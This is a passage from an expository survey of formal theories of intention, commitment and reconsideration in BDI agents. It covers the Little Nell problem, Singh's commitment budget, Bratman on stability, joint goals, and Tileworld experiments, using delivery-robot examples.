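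Rao and Georgeff therefore prove another theorem, about a single-minded agent that intends one simple action at every moment and performs it. The agent must also preserve its beliefs: if it believes before acting that $p$ will still be achievable afterwards, it must still believe that $p$ is achievable once it has acted. Such an agent eventually believes that it has succeeded. This theorem takes the agent's actions into account, but the agent can't control the new condition any more than the old one. They say that the condition is reasonable to expect in a world free of surprises, which rules out cases like the closed bridge.

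An agent that believes these theorems might seem to have a reason to stop trying, a difficulty that Drew McDermott described in 1982 as the "Little Nell" problem. A rescuer intends to save a girl in mortal danger, concludes that she will therefore be safe, and drops the intention as no longer needed. Rao and Georgeff answer that the rescuer believes he will succeed only if he goes on acting as he intends and his beliefs hold up, so he can see that stopping might leave her in danger. Meyer and colleagues add that believing she is safe on some branch still leaves other branches on which she isn't. Under the axioms, too, the rescuer can drop the intention as a success only when he believes that she *is* safe.

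Khan reports two objections to success theorems of this kind. One is that a theory should derive the absence of endless delay from its other axioms instead of assuming it. The other, from Singh, is that the theorems leave out what the agent is able to do. In Singh's alternative, an agent succeeds if its strategy is bound to lead to $p$, it knows how to follow that strategy, and it always takes the actions it knows will carry the strategy through. *Formal Methods in DAI*, which Singh wrote with Rao and Georgeff, lists as a requirement that persistence should *not* guarantee success. To show what persistence lacks, the chapter gives the example of a person who can dial every combination on a safe but doesn't know which one opens it.

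### Means and ends

Rao and Georgeff also allow mixed strategies, and they single out an agent that is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. Such an agent can change its ends, but it doesn't reconsider a means once it has committed to it.

Suppose there were also a ferry across the river. A robot with this strategy intends to get the sample to the laboratory and, as a means, to drive over the bridge. If the ferry turned out to be slightly faster, the robot would keep to the bridge, which saves it from repeatedly comparing routes. If the bridge closed, it would drop the intention to drive across but still intend to deliver the sample, and could then consider the ferry.

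Single-minded commitment works less well when the end changes. If the laboratory cancels the test, the robot can drop the end. But it still believes that it can drive over the bridge, so the single-minded axiom makes it do so for no reason. Rao and Georgeff presumably mean that the agent doesn't reconsider a means while it still has the end, but the axiom doesn't include this condition. Cohen and Levesque's relativised goals allow for it, since an agent can hold the means relative to the end.

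Rao and Georgeff equate Cohen and Levesque's *fanatical* agent, which has ordinary persistent goals, with a competent single-minded agent. They describe an agent with relativised commitment as competent and open-minded about both means and ends. Neither match is exact. At 9:30 a fanatical robot carries on, while a single-minded one may stop. Competence doesn't remove this difference, because it makes an agent's beliefs true but not complete, so the robot can be uncertain about the wind without having any false belief. The second match is inexact because an agent can drop a relativised goal early only if it believes that a particular condition has failed, whereas an open-minded agent needs only a change of goal.

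### The robot under each strategy

The table assumes strong realism and the link between intentions and goals. The robot starts each row with the intention it formed at 9:00, except in the third row, which continues from the second.

| What happens | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30: high winds may close the bridge | keeps the intention and doesn't accept the doubt | drops it | drops it |
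| 10:00: a notice announces that the bridge has closed for good | keeps the intention and doesn't believe the notice | drops it | drops it |
| 11:00: news comes that the bridge will reopen | still has the intention | has it only if it forms it again | has it only if it forms it again |
| The bridge is open, but the robot no longer wants to deliver the sample | keeps the intention | keeps the intention | drops it |

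The blind robot looks best at 11:00 only because the notice was wrong. The other two robots have no rule that restores the intention. Rao and Georgeff give axioms only for maintaining intentions, and leave forming and reconsidering them to other work.

*Formal Methods in DAI* proposes a rule that depends on the course of events instead of the agent's beliefs. The agent selects certain paths into the future and intends whatever comes true on all of them. As long as events follow one of those paths, it may select only continuations of those paths. Suppose that at 9:00 the robot's selected paths included one on which the bridge closed, reopened and let the sample through. At 10:00 events would still be on that path, so the robot would have to keep its intention even though it believed the intention was hopeless. The rule happens to give a useful result here, but a robot can't apply it by consulting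 its beliefs. The rule also conflicts with the chapter's requirement that intentions be consistent with beliefs about what will happen. According to the chapter, handling commitment will probably take more subtlety.

Under open-minded commitment, the robot drops its goal and intention to deliver the sample if the bridge closes or if it stops wanting to make the delivery. The logic represents both outcomes in the same way, so the robot's remaining goals and intentions don't show whether it still wants the sample delivered.

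## Reasons to drop a goal other than success and impossibility

Open-minded commitment puts no limit on an agent's reasons for dropping a goal, while Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals can end in only two ways. Many ordinary reasons for giving up a goal are therefore allowed under the first rule but not the second. *The Little Nell Problem* (Thomason 2016) lists seven grounds on which an agent should abandon an intention. The examples below are variations on the delivery robot, and the last column applies Cohen and Levesque's rule to them.

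| Ground | Example | May the robot drop a persistent goal? |
|---|---|---|
| It has achieved the goal | The sample is at the laboratory | Yes |
| It thinks the goal impossible | The bridge has closed for good | Yes |
| A new opportunity makes a competing goal preferable | A hospital nearby urgently needs a courier | No |
| New information removes the reason for wanting the goal | The laboratory cancels the test | Only if it held the goal relative to that reason |
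| The goal would cost it a more important one | The trip would drain the battery it needs for an emergency run | No |
| Something undermines a belief that the intention depends on | The label on the sample turns out to be wrong | Only if it held the goal relative to that belief being true |
| The goal will come about anyway | The laboratory is sending a van for the sample | No |

Thomason credits Cohen and Levesque with only the first two grounds, which is a little unfair because it leaves out goals held relative to a condition. He allows that they might be able to cover more of the list, but expects a thorough attempt to produce a very different theory, because persistence matters so much in theirs. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes seem to recognize this difficulty in *On Acting Together*. They suggest in a footnote that it would be better to give an agent changing priorities and let it drop a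 goal that conflicts with a more important one, which would allow the robot with the low battery to abandon its goal.

According to Thomason, the two-exit rule may work well for agents that take orders, as most robots do. Their main goals are someone else's commands, so how well they maintain those goals themselves may matter less. An agent that forms its own goals needs to be more flexible. The argument about robots seems right for the cancelled test, which the laboratory will know about before the robot does, but it is less convincing for the battery. A robot that discovers halfway across town that the trip will leave it without power knows something its owner doesn't, and a good servant in that position would stop, or at least ask.

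### Little Nell

The last ground in the table is harder to state than it looks, as McDermott (1982) shows with the Little Nell problem in *A Temporal Logic for Reasoning About Processes and Plans*. Nell is tied to the railway tracks, and a train is coming. A problem-solving program called Dudley has a rule that if the train is going to hit Nell, it must move her.

1. Dudley predicts that the train will hit Nell, so he concludes that he must move her.
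2. He works out a plan for reaching her. She is close enough, so he adds to his picture of the future that he will carry out the plan.
3. In this new picture, the train doesn't hit Nell.
4. Dudley has a routine that deletes plans he no longer needs. The reason for this plan was that the train would hit Nell. He no longer believes that, so the routine deletes the plan.
5. Without the plan, the train hits Nell after all, and Dudley is back at the first step.

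Depending on how he is programmed, Dudley may repeat this loop forever or stop partway through, wrongly believing that Nell is safe. In Thomason's version, he stops and the train kills her.

The story depends on two plausible principles. The first is that an agent who intends something believes it will happen. Thomason argues that planning relies on such beliefs. Someone who intends to spend August in London can plan to see a play at the Globe that month and rule out the opera in San Francisco, because she believes she will be in London. The second is that an agent should drop an intention if its goal will come about anyway. Thomason's example is Alex, who intends to buy beer for the weekend until a visiting friend says she will bring some.

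Bratman would reject the first principle as a general rule, since a person can intend to stop at the bookstore without believing that he will. But many agents are confident that they will carry out their plans, and it would be odd if Dudley could save Nell only when he doubted himself. The error must therefore be in how Dudley applies the second principle.

### Three replies

Thomason reports that Cohen and Levesque respond by doing without the second principle. If Nell needs rescuing only once, Dudley's intention is a persistent goal, and he keeps it until he believes that he has rescued her or never will. Nell is then rescued, but Alex must also go to the shop. His friend hasn't brought the beer yet and he can still buy some, so he has neither reason to drop his goal.

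Making Alex's intention to buy beer relative to his goal of having beer doesn't help. Let $p$ be "there is beer in the house". Alex could drop the intention if he came to believe that he no longer had $\mathrm{GOAL}(\Diamond p)$. But when his friend makes her offer, he comes to believe $\Diamond p$, and under realism he has whatever he believes as a goal. He therefore can't lose that goal while he expects the beer. He would need a condition such as "there will be no beer unless I buy it", and the original problem was how to formulate such conditions.

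Andrew Haas proposed in 1985 that Dudley acts because Nell *might* die. Once he has a plan, he believes that she will live, but there is still a possible future in which the train hits her, so he still has a reason to act. Thomason objects that agents would then keep too many intentions. There is always a remote possibility that Alex's friend will forget the beer, yet Alex can sensibly stay at home. Mere possibilities would also give agents too many reasons to act. A share price might rise and might fall, so an investor would have reason to plan both to buy and to sell. If a villain is about to toss a coin to decide whether to tie Nell to the tracks or throw her in the river, Dudley would have to adopt contradictory goals. Haas could perhaps answer the coin example with a conditional intention to go to the tracks on heads and to the river on tails, but the beer example is harder for him to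 answer.

According to McDermott, Dudley needs to represent the thought "Nell is going to be mashed unless I save her", and "unless" is not a simple notion. McDermott sketches a solution near the end of his paper, although Thomason says he declined to formalise one. Dudley keeps two sets of possible futures, one in which he moves Nell and one in which he doesn't. His reason for moving her is that she dies in the futures where he doesn't. This reason still holds even though he expects to move her and so doesn't expect those futures to happen. If he learns that a colleague, Dick Daring, is going to free Nell in two minutes, she also survives in the futures where Dudley doesn't move her, and the task of moving her disappears from his database.

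Thomason arrives at much the same idea by testing three versions of a rule. Under the first, an agent drops an intention if it believes the goal would come about even if the agent did nothing. But Dudley, who intends to save Nell, will always be doing something. If his only other option is to cook breakfast, he needs to know whether Nell would die if he did that.

Under the second version, the agent abandons the intention if the goal would come about without its *present plan*. Suppose two equally good routes lead to the tracks and Dudley has chosen one. If he didn't follow that plan, he would take the other route and still save Nell, so this rule would have him abandon a good plan.

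Thomason settles on the third version, under which you should abandon an intention if you believe its goal would come about even if you acted on *no* plan to achieve it. Dudley keeps his intention under this rule because Nell dies if he takes neither route, while Alex drops his because his friend will bring beer whatever he does.

A program can approximate this rule by checking only what would happen if the agent kept to its earlier plans, instead of examining every possible course of action. Before Dudley heard about Nell, he was going to make breakfast and read a novel, so he only has to check whether she would survive if he did that. Alternatively, a program can record the reasons for its beliefs, as McDermott's does, and check whether its belief that the goal will come about depends on a belief about its own intended actions. Dudley's belief that Nell will live depends on his going to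 the tracks, while Alex's belief about the beer depends only on his friend.

Under Thomason's rule, an agent drops an intention while it still wants the outcome and expects it to happen. If the laboratory's van is coming for the sample, the delivery robot can stop planning the trip, but it should still care whether the sample arrives, because the van may break down. McDermott's record of reasons offers a way to recover, since the task disappears when its reason does and should return if news of the breakdown restores that reason. This works because Dudley's rule about Nell stays in force throughout.

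### Two rescuers

Thomason leaves one case open. Dudley promises Dick that he will rescue Nell if Dick doesn't, and Dick makes the same promise to Dudley. Both are sincere, each believes the other, and they can't communicate afterwards. Dudley reasons that if he stayed at home, Dick would save her, so he drops his intention. Dick reasons the same way, and Nell dies. If each goes one step further and predicts that the other will stay at home, both set out. With another step, both stay at home again. The two always do the same thing because their situations are symmetrical, and the rule doesn't specify where the reasoning should stop.

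Thomason doesn't count this against his rule, because he thinks common sense gives no definite answer either. He seems to dismiss the problem too quickly. Most people would say that both men should go, because if both go, one of them wastes a morning, whereas if neither goes, Nell dies. The rule can't take account of this because it depends only on what the agent believes would happen, not on how bad it would be to be wrong. Thomason mentions using probabilities instead of beliefs but doesn't pursue this, partly because degrees of belief are hard to combine with means-end reasoning.

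### Singh's dilemma

Adding reasons to drop a goal one at a time may also miss a more general problem. Singh (1991), in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, imagines Joe, who intends to go to Mars and then realises that he doesn't want to do the training. He hasn't been to Mars, and he doesn't believe that he never will, so neither success nor impossibility lets him drop the intention. A relative condition needn't help him either, because he wanted to go so that history books would mention him as a pioneer of interplanetary travel, and he still wants that. Under Cohen and Levesque's rule, he must therefore keep an intention that he could sensibly give up.

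Singh considers loosening the rule so that an agent could also drop a goal that would come about without the agent using any resources, or one that now takes too many resources to pursue. This would release both Alex and Joe. But the rule would then amount to "keep an intention for as long as it is worth keeping", which Singh objects is a tautology. To follow it, an agent has to work out at every moment whether the intention still has positive expected utility. An agent that does this could choose the best action each time and would have no use for intentions, which were meant to save it from continually rethinking.

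So the rule is either too strict or makes intentions redundant. Singh thinks the original rule is just a special case of the looser one, since an intention has no positive expected utility once the agent believes that it has succeeded or never will. The original rule holds Joe to his intention for too long, but it takes much less computation to apply because an agent only has to check for two beliefs and doesn't have to calculate any utilities.

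### A budget of effort

Singh's alternative is to treat commitment as a quantity, roughly the effort that an agent is willing to spend on an intention before thinking about it again. He writes $\mathrm{Commits}(x,p,c)$ for "agent $x$ is committed to achieving $p$ to level $c$". The agent intends $p$ if $c$ is greater than zero. The intention itself is either on or off, and the number only measures how entrenched it is. Four constraints do most of the work:

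- When the agent deliberates and adopts an intention, it sets $c$ equal to the utility that it expects from achieving $p$.
- An action for the sake of $p$ that costs $u$ reduces the commitment from $c$ to $c-u$.
- If every action that the agent could take for $p$ costs more than the remaining commitment, it must eventually deliberate.
- An agent that believes it has achieved $p$ must also eventually deliberate, though not necessarily at once.

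After deliberating, the agent can drop the intention or renew it with a new budget. In one of Singh's examples, a person is committed to being at the airport by six. If no taxi stops, she may walk to a better spot, rent a car or ask a friend for a lift. Suppose being there on time is worth 100 to her, with costs in the same made-up units.

| What happens | Cost | Commitment left |
|---|---|---|
| She decides to be at the airport by six | 0 | 100 |
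| She waits for a taxi outside her flat | 15 | 85 |
| She walks to a busier street and waits there | 20 | 65 |
| The only option left is to rent a car for 80 | none yet | 65, which is too little, so she deliberates |

If arriving at the airport by six is still worth 100, renting the car for 80 is worthwhile. She renews her commitment at 100, rents the car and has 20 left. She has now spent 115 on something worth 100, but this needn't be a mistake, because she could not recover the first 35. The budget determines when she reconsiders and does not limit her total spending. If her flight had been delayed and arriving by six were now worth only 50, she would drop the intention.

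The budget can also keep her going after she ought to stop. Suppose she is waiting on the busier street when she hears news that lowers the value of arriving by six o'clock to 30. A taxi then pulls up, and the ride will cost 40. She has 65 left in her budget, so she doesn't have to deliberate, and if she takes the taxi she loses 10. An agent that recalculated at every step would have avoided the loss but spent effort recalculating each time. Singh expects that agents who think slowly will usually do better by deliberating carefully once in a while.

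Singh also derives a limit on commitment to means. If everything an agent does to get a taxi is also an action for getting to the airport, her commitments to both shrink together. She can't be more committed to the taxi than to the airport, or she would keep hailing taxis after her commitment to the airport had run out. This limit avoids a problem with combining single-minded commitment to means and open-minded commitment to ends, which would have a robot drive across a bridge after losing its reason to cross.

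The budget deals with the first half of Singh's dilemma. Joe may deliberate whenever he likes, so he can give up Mars because he hates the training. The budget deals less well with the second half. The constraints specify when an agent must deliberate, but Singh says that his framework neither prevents nor requires deliberation at other times. An agent that deliberated at every moment would therefore satisfy all four constraints, yet Singh said that intentions were useless to such an agent. Suppose a designer instead forbids deliberation until the budget runs out. If going to Mars is worth 100 to Joe and each week of training uses up 1, he could spend nearly two years in a course he hates before reconsidering. A designer therefore still needs a rule for which events should trigger deliberation early.

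### Bratman on stability

In Bratman's account of stability, an agent who comes to believe that an intended action is impossible must reconsider it, while one who finds another reason in favour of the plan normally has no cause to. The difficult cases fall between these two. Suppose someone decides to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert. On arrival he finds that the tickets cost more than he expected, though he has enough money, or he hears on the way that a string quartet is also playing that evening. He can still go to the theatre, but he now has less reason to go or a new alternative to consider.

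Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report on what looks best given the agent's present beliefs. On this view, there is no general reason to stick to an intention if those beliefs turn out to be wrong. Bratman replies that reconsidering takes time and can unsettle other plans that depend on the intention. Suppose a theatregoer intends to see a play. Hearing a quartet instead would be better by 5 units, but thinking it over and rearranging the evening would lose him 8. He does well to see the play, even though he would have changed his mind if he had stopped to think. If the quartet were better by 20, it would be worth reconsidering.

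An agent can't tell whether reconsidering an intention is worthwhile without doing much of the thinking it is trying to avoid. Bratman argues that people mostly rely on habits of noticing some changes and ignoring others, rather than deciding each time whether to reconsider. A habit is reasonable if, over the long run, it can be expected to do well enough at getting the agent what it rationally wants. If a reasonable habit leads someone not to reconsider an intention that was reasonable to begin with, carrying it out is reasonable too. The long-run benefits include coordination. Friends are more willing to make lunch appointments with someone who has a reputation for keeping them. A writer who knows that she won't abandon a book at the first excuse has more reason to put up with the early sacrifices.

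*The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, a more recent paper on human psychology by Eleanor Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, similarly explores how persistence that often looks irrational could come from useful mechanisms. Persistence may save mental effort, protect decisions from interference, and keep people motivated when no reward is in sight. Bratman also makes the point about effort, but the one about motivation is new.

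Habits offer a way out of Singh's dilemma. The rule "keep an intention for as long as it is worth keeping" makes intentions redundant only if the agent has to apply it moment by moment. A designer can instead use the rule as the standard for choosing habits, which the agent then follows without calculation. Like Singh's budget, the habits will sometimes make the agent keep an intention for too long.

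This kind of two-level reasoning faces an old objection that J. J. C. Smart raised against moral theories that judge rules by their consequences and actions by the rules. Suppose someone keeps promises only because keeping them usually does good. If she can see that breaking a particular promise would do more good, keeping it looks like superstition. Similarly, a person with good habits of reconsideration could see that her plan has become a bad one and carry on out of habit. Bratman therefore restricts his account so that an agent must reconsider, whatever her habits, if it is obvious to her that doing so would be worthwhile and she has no special reason to distrust her judgement.

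Bratman added this restriction after reading Edward McClennen, who had argued that Bratman's approach could justify sticking to a plan even in such a case. McClennen's example adapts a puzzle by Gregory Kavka, in which a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin will make you ill but do no lasting harm. In McClennen's version, a machine also tests whether you can stick to the intention. The money arrives in the morning, before you have to drink. By the afternoon you have no reason to drink, whether or not you got the money, but a person who would reconsider then fails the test and gets nothing. McClennen recommends being resolute, which means drinking the toxin and ending up a millionaire. Bratman thinks that a reasonable person would reconsider in the afternoon, even though this disposition costs her the money.

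Bratman suspects that the answer may be different for machines. Designers can choose whichever general strategy works best in the long run and build it in, without having to act against their own judgement on the day. If a resolute strategy did best over some range of cases, it might suit a machine even though Bratman would not recommend it to a reflective person. Under Cohen and Levesque's strict rule, an agent that could adopt a persistent goal of drinking the toxin, not relative to any further reason, would keep the goal through the afternoon and earn the million, whereas an agent that kept its intentions only while they were worth keeping would not.

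### A cheap test for reconsidering

Bratman doesn't specify which habits an artificial agent should have. Cariani proposed one in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024 to specify the 1988 architecture's filter override, which lets some incompatible options through to deliberation. An agent could compare how desirable the new option and the current plan are overall, and reopen the question if the difference is large enough. Cariani objects that deliberation presumably makes the same comparison, so the check would take about as much computation as the deliberation it is supposed to save. Comparing a score, such as points in a game, takes little computation but works only for tasks that have one.

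His solution is to compare options one factor at a time, using only factors that the agent already knows or can estimate at almost no cost. Let $d_1,\dots,d_n$ be these factors, with a threshold $\tau_i$ for each. The agent reconsiders if, for at least one $i$,

$$d_i(\text{alternative})-d_i(\text{current plan})>\tau_i.$$

In Cariani's example of reconsideration, a woman has booked a trip to New York to see a musical when one of her favourite artists announces a show near Washington. If one factor is how much she likes the performer, she can see at once that the new show does much better on it, so she reopens the question of which to see. She considers whether she can get her money back for the hotel only later, when she deliberates, and she may still decide to go to New York.

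Cariani compares the alternative only with the agent's current answer to the same question, such as "which show shall I see?". If the agent's plans don't answer that question yet, the override doesn't apply, and ordinary planning handles the alternative. The test also excludes factors that would take effort to find out, so that the agent doesn't spend too long deciding whether to decide.

The test would help Joe. Once he knows what the training is like, he can see that staying on Earth is far more comfortable than going to Mars, so he reconsiders without having to work out the total value of the trip. The test's weakness is that it ignores trade-offs. If "stay in the depot" counts as an answer to the question of what to do this morning, it will always use less energy than making the delivery. With a low threshold for energy, the robot would reopen the question every morning, but with a high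 one it might ignore a short cut that would save half its charge. Cariani leaves the thresholds open and wants to see his proposal compared with others in simulations.

### Shared goals

All these rules concern an agent that can drop a goal without telling anyone. Levesque and colleagues use a convoy of two cars to show why this doesn't work for a team. Driver A leads, and driver B follows until B knows the way home. Suppose each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he concludes that the goal is impossible and drops it. He can then speed off, leaving B puzzled. If B recognises the road, he has achieved his goal and can pull over without letting A know.

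Even two considerate drivers would have trouble if driver B were following driver A to find the way. If B pulls over because of engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on. B may foresee this and be afraid to stop.

Treating the team as one big agent doesn't solve the problem, because one member may make a private discovery. This approach defines a shared commitment as one in which the members keep a goal until they *mutually* believe that they have achieved it or never will, meaning that both believe it, both believe that the other believes it, and so on. When A alone comes to believe that the goal is impossible, he has to give it up, so the two no longer share it. But they don't yet mutually believe that it is impossible, so the definition required them to keep it, which implies that they never had a shared commitment.

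Levesque and colleagues therefore require each member to keep something weaker, which they call a *weak goal*. Write $\mathrm{MB}$ for mutual belief between $x$ and $y$. Agent $x$ has a weak goal that $p$ if one of three things is true:

$$\begin{aligned}&\neg\mathrm{BEL}_x(p)\wedge\mathrm{GOAL}_x(\Diamond p),\\&\mathrm{BEL}_x(p)\wedge\mathrm{GOAL}_x(\Diamond\,\mathrm{MB}(p)),\\&\mathrm{BEL}_x(\Box\neg p)\wedge\mathrm{GOAL}_x(\Diamond\,\mathrm{MB}(\Box\neg p)).\end{aligned}$$

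Agent $x$ has the weak goal if it is still pursuing $p$, if it believes $p$ is true and wants both agents to know that, or if it believes $p$ will never be true and wants both agents to know that. Two agents have a *joint persistent goal* if they mutually believe that $p$ is false and that both want it to be true, and if they will keep mutually believing that each has the weak goal until they mutually believe that $p$ is true or never will be.

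A member who privately finds the goal impossible must therefore drop it, but acquires a new persistent goal of making the impossibility mutually known. In the convoy, A has to signal to B before leaving, and B has to signal when he recognises the road. Smith and Cohen, in *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language speech-acts*, describe the same duty for a member who discovers that the reason for the goal has lapsed. This matters for agents that take orders. If the laboratory and the robot share the goal of delivering the sample and the laboratory cancels the test, it has to tell the robot so that the robot doesn't keep driving.

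The definition also makes each member individually committed to the goal, and a member can't drop it merely because he suspects that the other has. Levesque and colleagues argue that this persistence is rational because each member can count on the other to tell him if he is wasting his time, and because the project would collapse if both gave up at the first doubt. If Dudley and Dick had shared a joint goal of this kind, neither could have dropped the goal of saving Nell just because he expected the other to act, although the definition doesn't specify which of them has to save her.

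The account doesn't apply when one party doubts that the other is committed, because they then don't mutually believe that they share the goal and so have no joint commitment. For simplicity, Levesque and colleagues also assume that the members can always reach mutual belief, although a broken radio, for example, would prevent this, and that an agent who comes to think a goal is unachievable never changes its mind.

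The bridge example violates the second assumption. Suppose the robot shares its goal with a technician at the laboratory. At 10:00 it comes to believe that the sample will never arrive, so it drops the delivery goal and adopts the goal of telling her. If it reaches her at 10:05, they mutually believe that the delivery is impossible, and the joint commitment ends. When the bridge reopens at 11:00, neither of them is required to adopt the delivery goal again.

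But suppose the robot can't reach the technician before 11:00. The two have not reached mutual belief, so the robot must still have a weak goal. It no longer believes that the sample will never arrive, and it doesn't believe that the sample has arrived, so only the first of the three conditions can hold, and the robot must again have the goal of delivering the sample. Its obligation to the technician restores a goal that its own persistent goal could not, but only because it had not yet told her that the sample would never arrive.

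## Experiments on how often to reconsider

To apply a dropping rule, an agent has to check whether the rule's conditions hold, and checking takes time. The delivery robot drops its goal at 10:00 because it learns then that the bridge has closed. If it read the traffic notices only once a day, it could follow Cohen and Levesque's rule and still drive to a closed bridge. Stopping to read them at every corner would alert it to the closure promptly but might make the trip much longer. The designer therefore also needs a rule for when the agent should check.

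In *Robots with the Best of Intentions*, Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues (1999) say that an ideal agent would deliberate whenever this would change its intentions, and never otherwise. No real policy can get every case right, and neither can the override in the 1988 architecture, so researchers have compared simpler policies by experiment, mostly in a simulated world called the Tileworld.

### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

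In 1990, Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced the Tileworld, a grid where an agent scores points by pushing tiles into holes that appear and vanish at random. The Tileworld is an abstract version of a robot delivering messages around an office. Pollack and Ringuette's agent used the filter and override of the 1988 architecture. According to Cariani, it reconsidered its target only if another hole was worth more than the current one by at least a set margin.

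David Kinny and Michael Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simpler version of Tileworld without tiles, in which the agent scores by reaching a hole. They measured *effectiveness*, the agent's score divided by the score it could in principle have achieved, and averaged five games for each data point. They varied how fast the world changed, how long the agent took to make a plan, and how much of a plan it carried out before replanning. A cautious agent replanned after every step, a second agent after four steps, and a bold agent only after finishing its plan.

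An agent that replans more often spends more of its time planning. Suppose that making a plan takes as long as four steps. The cautious agent, which replans after every step, then spends four-fifths of its time planning, and the agent that replans after every four steps spends half. A bold agent with a twelve-step plan spends only a quarter, but if the hole it is heading for vanishes after the second step, it wastes the other ten.

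The results fit this trade-off. Bold agents did best when planning was slow and the world changed slowly. As planning became faster, cautious agents lost less by replanning, and in fast-changing worlds they did better than bold ones.

Kinny and Georgeff then changed the bold agent so that it dropped its plan as soon as its target vanished, and it now beat the more cautious agents throughout. This is close to a direct test of dropping a goal when it becomes impossible, because an agent can't score from a hole that no longer exists. The original bold agent was like Rao and Georgeff's blind agent, except that it stopped when it reached the end of its plan. The improved version was closer to a single-minded agent, or to one with a persistent goal, because it ignored every change except the one that made its goal impossible.

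The comparison also suggests that what triggers replanning matters more than how often the agent replans. For this reason, Cariani criticises policies based only on the passage of time. An agent heading for a valuable hole has no need to stop for a minor one, but it should probably replan if a much more valuable one appears, however recently it last did so. Unlike a real robot, Kinny and Georgeff's improved agent could detect that its target had disappeared without using any resources.

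### Filtering out new options

Pollack repeated and extended this work in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, using a richer Tileworld. The original game gave an agent little to deliberate about, because its only kind of goal was to fill holes, and how it filled a hole didn't affect the score. In the new version, tiles and holes had shapes, and matching them earned extra points. The agent could also build stockpiles of tiles, and it had to keep itself fueled. It could carry several tiles at once, but this used fuel faster.

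Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination. Each trial lasted 80,000 clock ticks, where one tick is the time the agent takes to move one unit. The most committed agent rarely reconsidered before finishing its plan, while the least committed one stopped to consider every change it perceived.

The most committed agent did better on average at every rate of change. The difference was statistically significant at all but the slowest and fastest of the eleven rates. In the slowest world, scores varied widely because an agent could sometimes complete every task. In the fastest, both agents failed at nearly everything. Between these extremes, the advantage of commitment grew as the world sped up and then shrank.

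Pollack explains the peak by two opposing effects. In a faster world, more options appear and the agent has less time to think about each, so ignoring most of them helps more. But the agent also completes a smaller share of the available tasks, so each missed opportunity hurts it more. There was also a point beyond which extra commitment stopped helping, and another below which reducing it further did no harm.

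Pollack found no rate of change at which the least committed agent did better, but Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agent did better than their original bold one in fast-changing worlds. This may be because the agents were committed to ignoring different things. Pollack's filter screens out new options that conflict with the current plan, but it doesn't make an agent keep walking towards a hole that has disappeared. The two studies also used different games, so this explanation is uncertain.

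### Agents that choose when to reconsider

In these experiments the designer fixed the degree of commitment in advance. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, let the agent adjust it while running. They adapted a theory by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald that treats deliberation as one of the agent's possible actions. The value of deliberating is the expected improvement in what the agent does next, minus the value lost by spending time thinking. The agent deliberates if the result is positive and otherwise continues with its plan.

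An exact calculation would take too long, so their Tileworld agent uses a rough estimate. Let $d$ be its distance from the hole it is heading for, $\bar d$ its average distance from all the squares on the grid, and $h$ its estimate of how many holes have appeared since it last deliberated. The agent carries on if

$$d<\frac{\bar d}{h},$$

and deliberates otherwise. Suppose the average distance is 12 and the agent estimates that three new holes have appeared, so that the right-hand side is 4. If its target is three steps away, it keeps going. If the target is six steps away, it reconsiders, because there may well be a closer hole by now.

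Schut and Wooldridge compared this adaptive agent with a cautious agent that replanned before every action and a bold one that never replanned in the middle of a plan. They used a 20-by-20 grid and ran 25 trials of 15,000 time steps for each setting. The world advanced between 1 and 80 steps for each step of the agent, and making a plan took 0, 1, 2 or 4 time steps.

When the planning cost was zero, the adaptive agent did best at every rate of change. The bold agent beat the cautious one in worlds that changed slowly, but the cautious agent overtook it once the world took about 28 steps for each of the agent's. As the planning cost rose, the adaptive agent's advantage over the bold one shrank. At a planning cost of 4, the two were about equally effective, and the cautious agent's effectiveness had fallen most. Schut and Wooldridge still prefer the adaptive agent because it made far fewer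 moves, which matters for a battery-powered robot but did not affect the score in this game.

The adaptive agent also became less committed as planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain that the world changes more during a longer period of planning, which gives the agent more reason to reconsider. But longer planning also gives the agent more reason to keep the plan it has, and their Tileworld rule has no term for planning time, although the theory behind it does. An agent that took this time into account might well have reconsidered less often.

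Cariani doubts that the two sides of the formula are good estimates of what they stand for. The rule doesn't account for the values of the holes or how close the new ones are, and it makes an agent near the edge of the grid more likely to keep its plan simply because the average distance is greater there. It also includes no direct test of whether the target still exists. Schut and Wooldridge's bold agent had no such test either, so their results don't establish whether the adaptive agent would beat a bold agent that gave up on vanished holes.

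None of these experiments measured how far the agents fell short of the best possible play. Simari and Parsons, in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, tried to find out using a *Markov decision process*. This is a model of the probable results of each action in each state of the world, from which a program can calculate the best action for every state in advance. The difficulty is the number of states. On an $n$-by-$n$ grid the agent can be on any of $n^2$ squares, and each square may or may not have a hole, so the total is

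$$n^2\,2^{n^2}.$$

A 3-by-3 grid has 4,608 states, but a 7-by-7 grid has about $10^{16}$. Simari and Parsons therefore used approximations, such as a policy that considers only the nearest one, two or three holes. On the 7-by-7 grid, these policies outperformed an adaptive BDI agent based on Schut's work, but the BDI agent did better on a 20-by-20 grid. A designer who can calculate a good response to every situation in advance may not need an agent that commits to its intentions, but calculating every response becomes impractical even in quite a simple world.

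### The closed door

Simari and Parsons list the main simplifications in this version of the Tileworld. The agent spends time on planning but none on observing the world, whose state it always knows perfectly. Its plans are always correct, and each is for reaching only one hole. The delivery robot may have to spend time on both planning and observing, since it might have to drive to the river to find out whether the bridge is open.

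The Tileworld agent also has no lasting desire to fill any particular hole. It always wants points, but it can get them from other holes, so it loses nothing by forgetting one that has vanished. The delivery robot, by contrast, has only one errand. Kinny and Georgeff's result is therefore good evidence for dropping a hopeless *plan*, but it provides little evidence about whether to keep the desire behind it.

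A simulation by Parsons and colleagues comes closer to the bridge example. A robot called Milou has to collect potato crisps from rooms A and B and take them to a laboratory for tasting. One program plans and carries out each journey and continually reports how adequate its current plan is, from 0 to 1. A second program uses these reports to decide when to reconsider Milou's intentions.

1. Milou sets out for room A and finds the main door closed. The adequacy of the plan falls to 0.
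2. The first program finds another route, through a corridor full of boxes, and rates it at only about 0.2.
3. The second program reconsiders and sends Milou to room B first.
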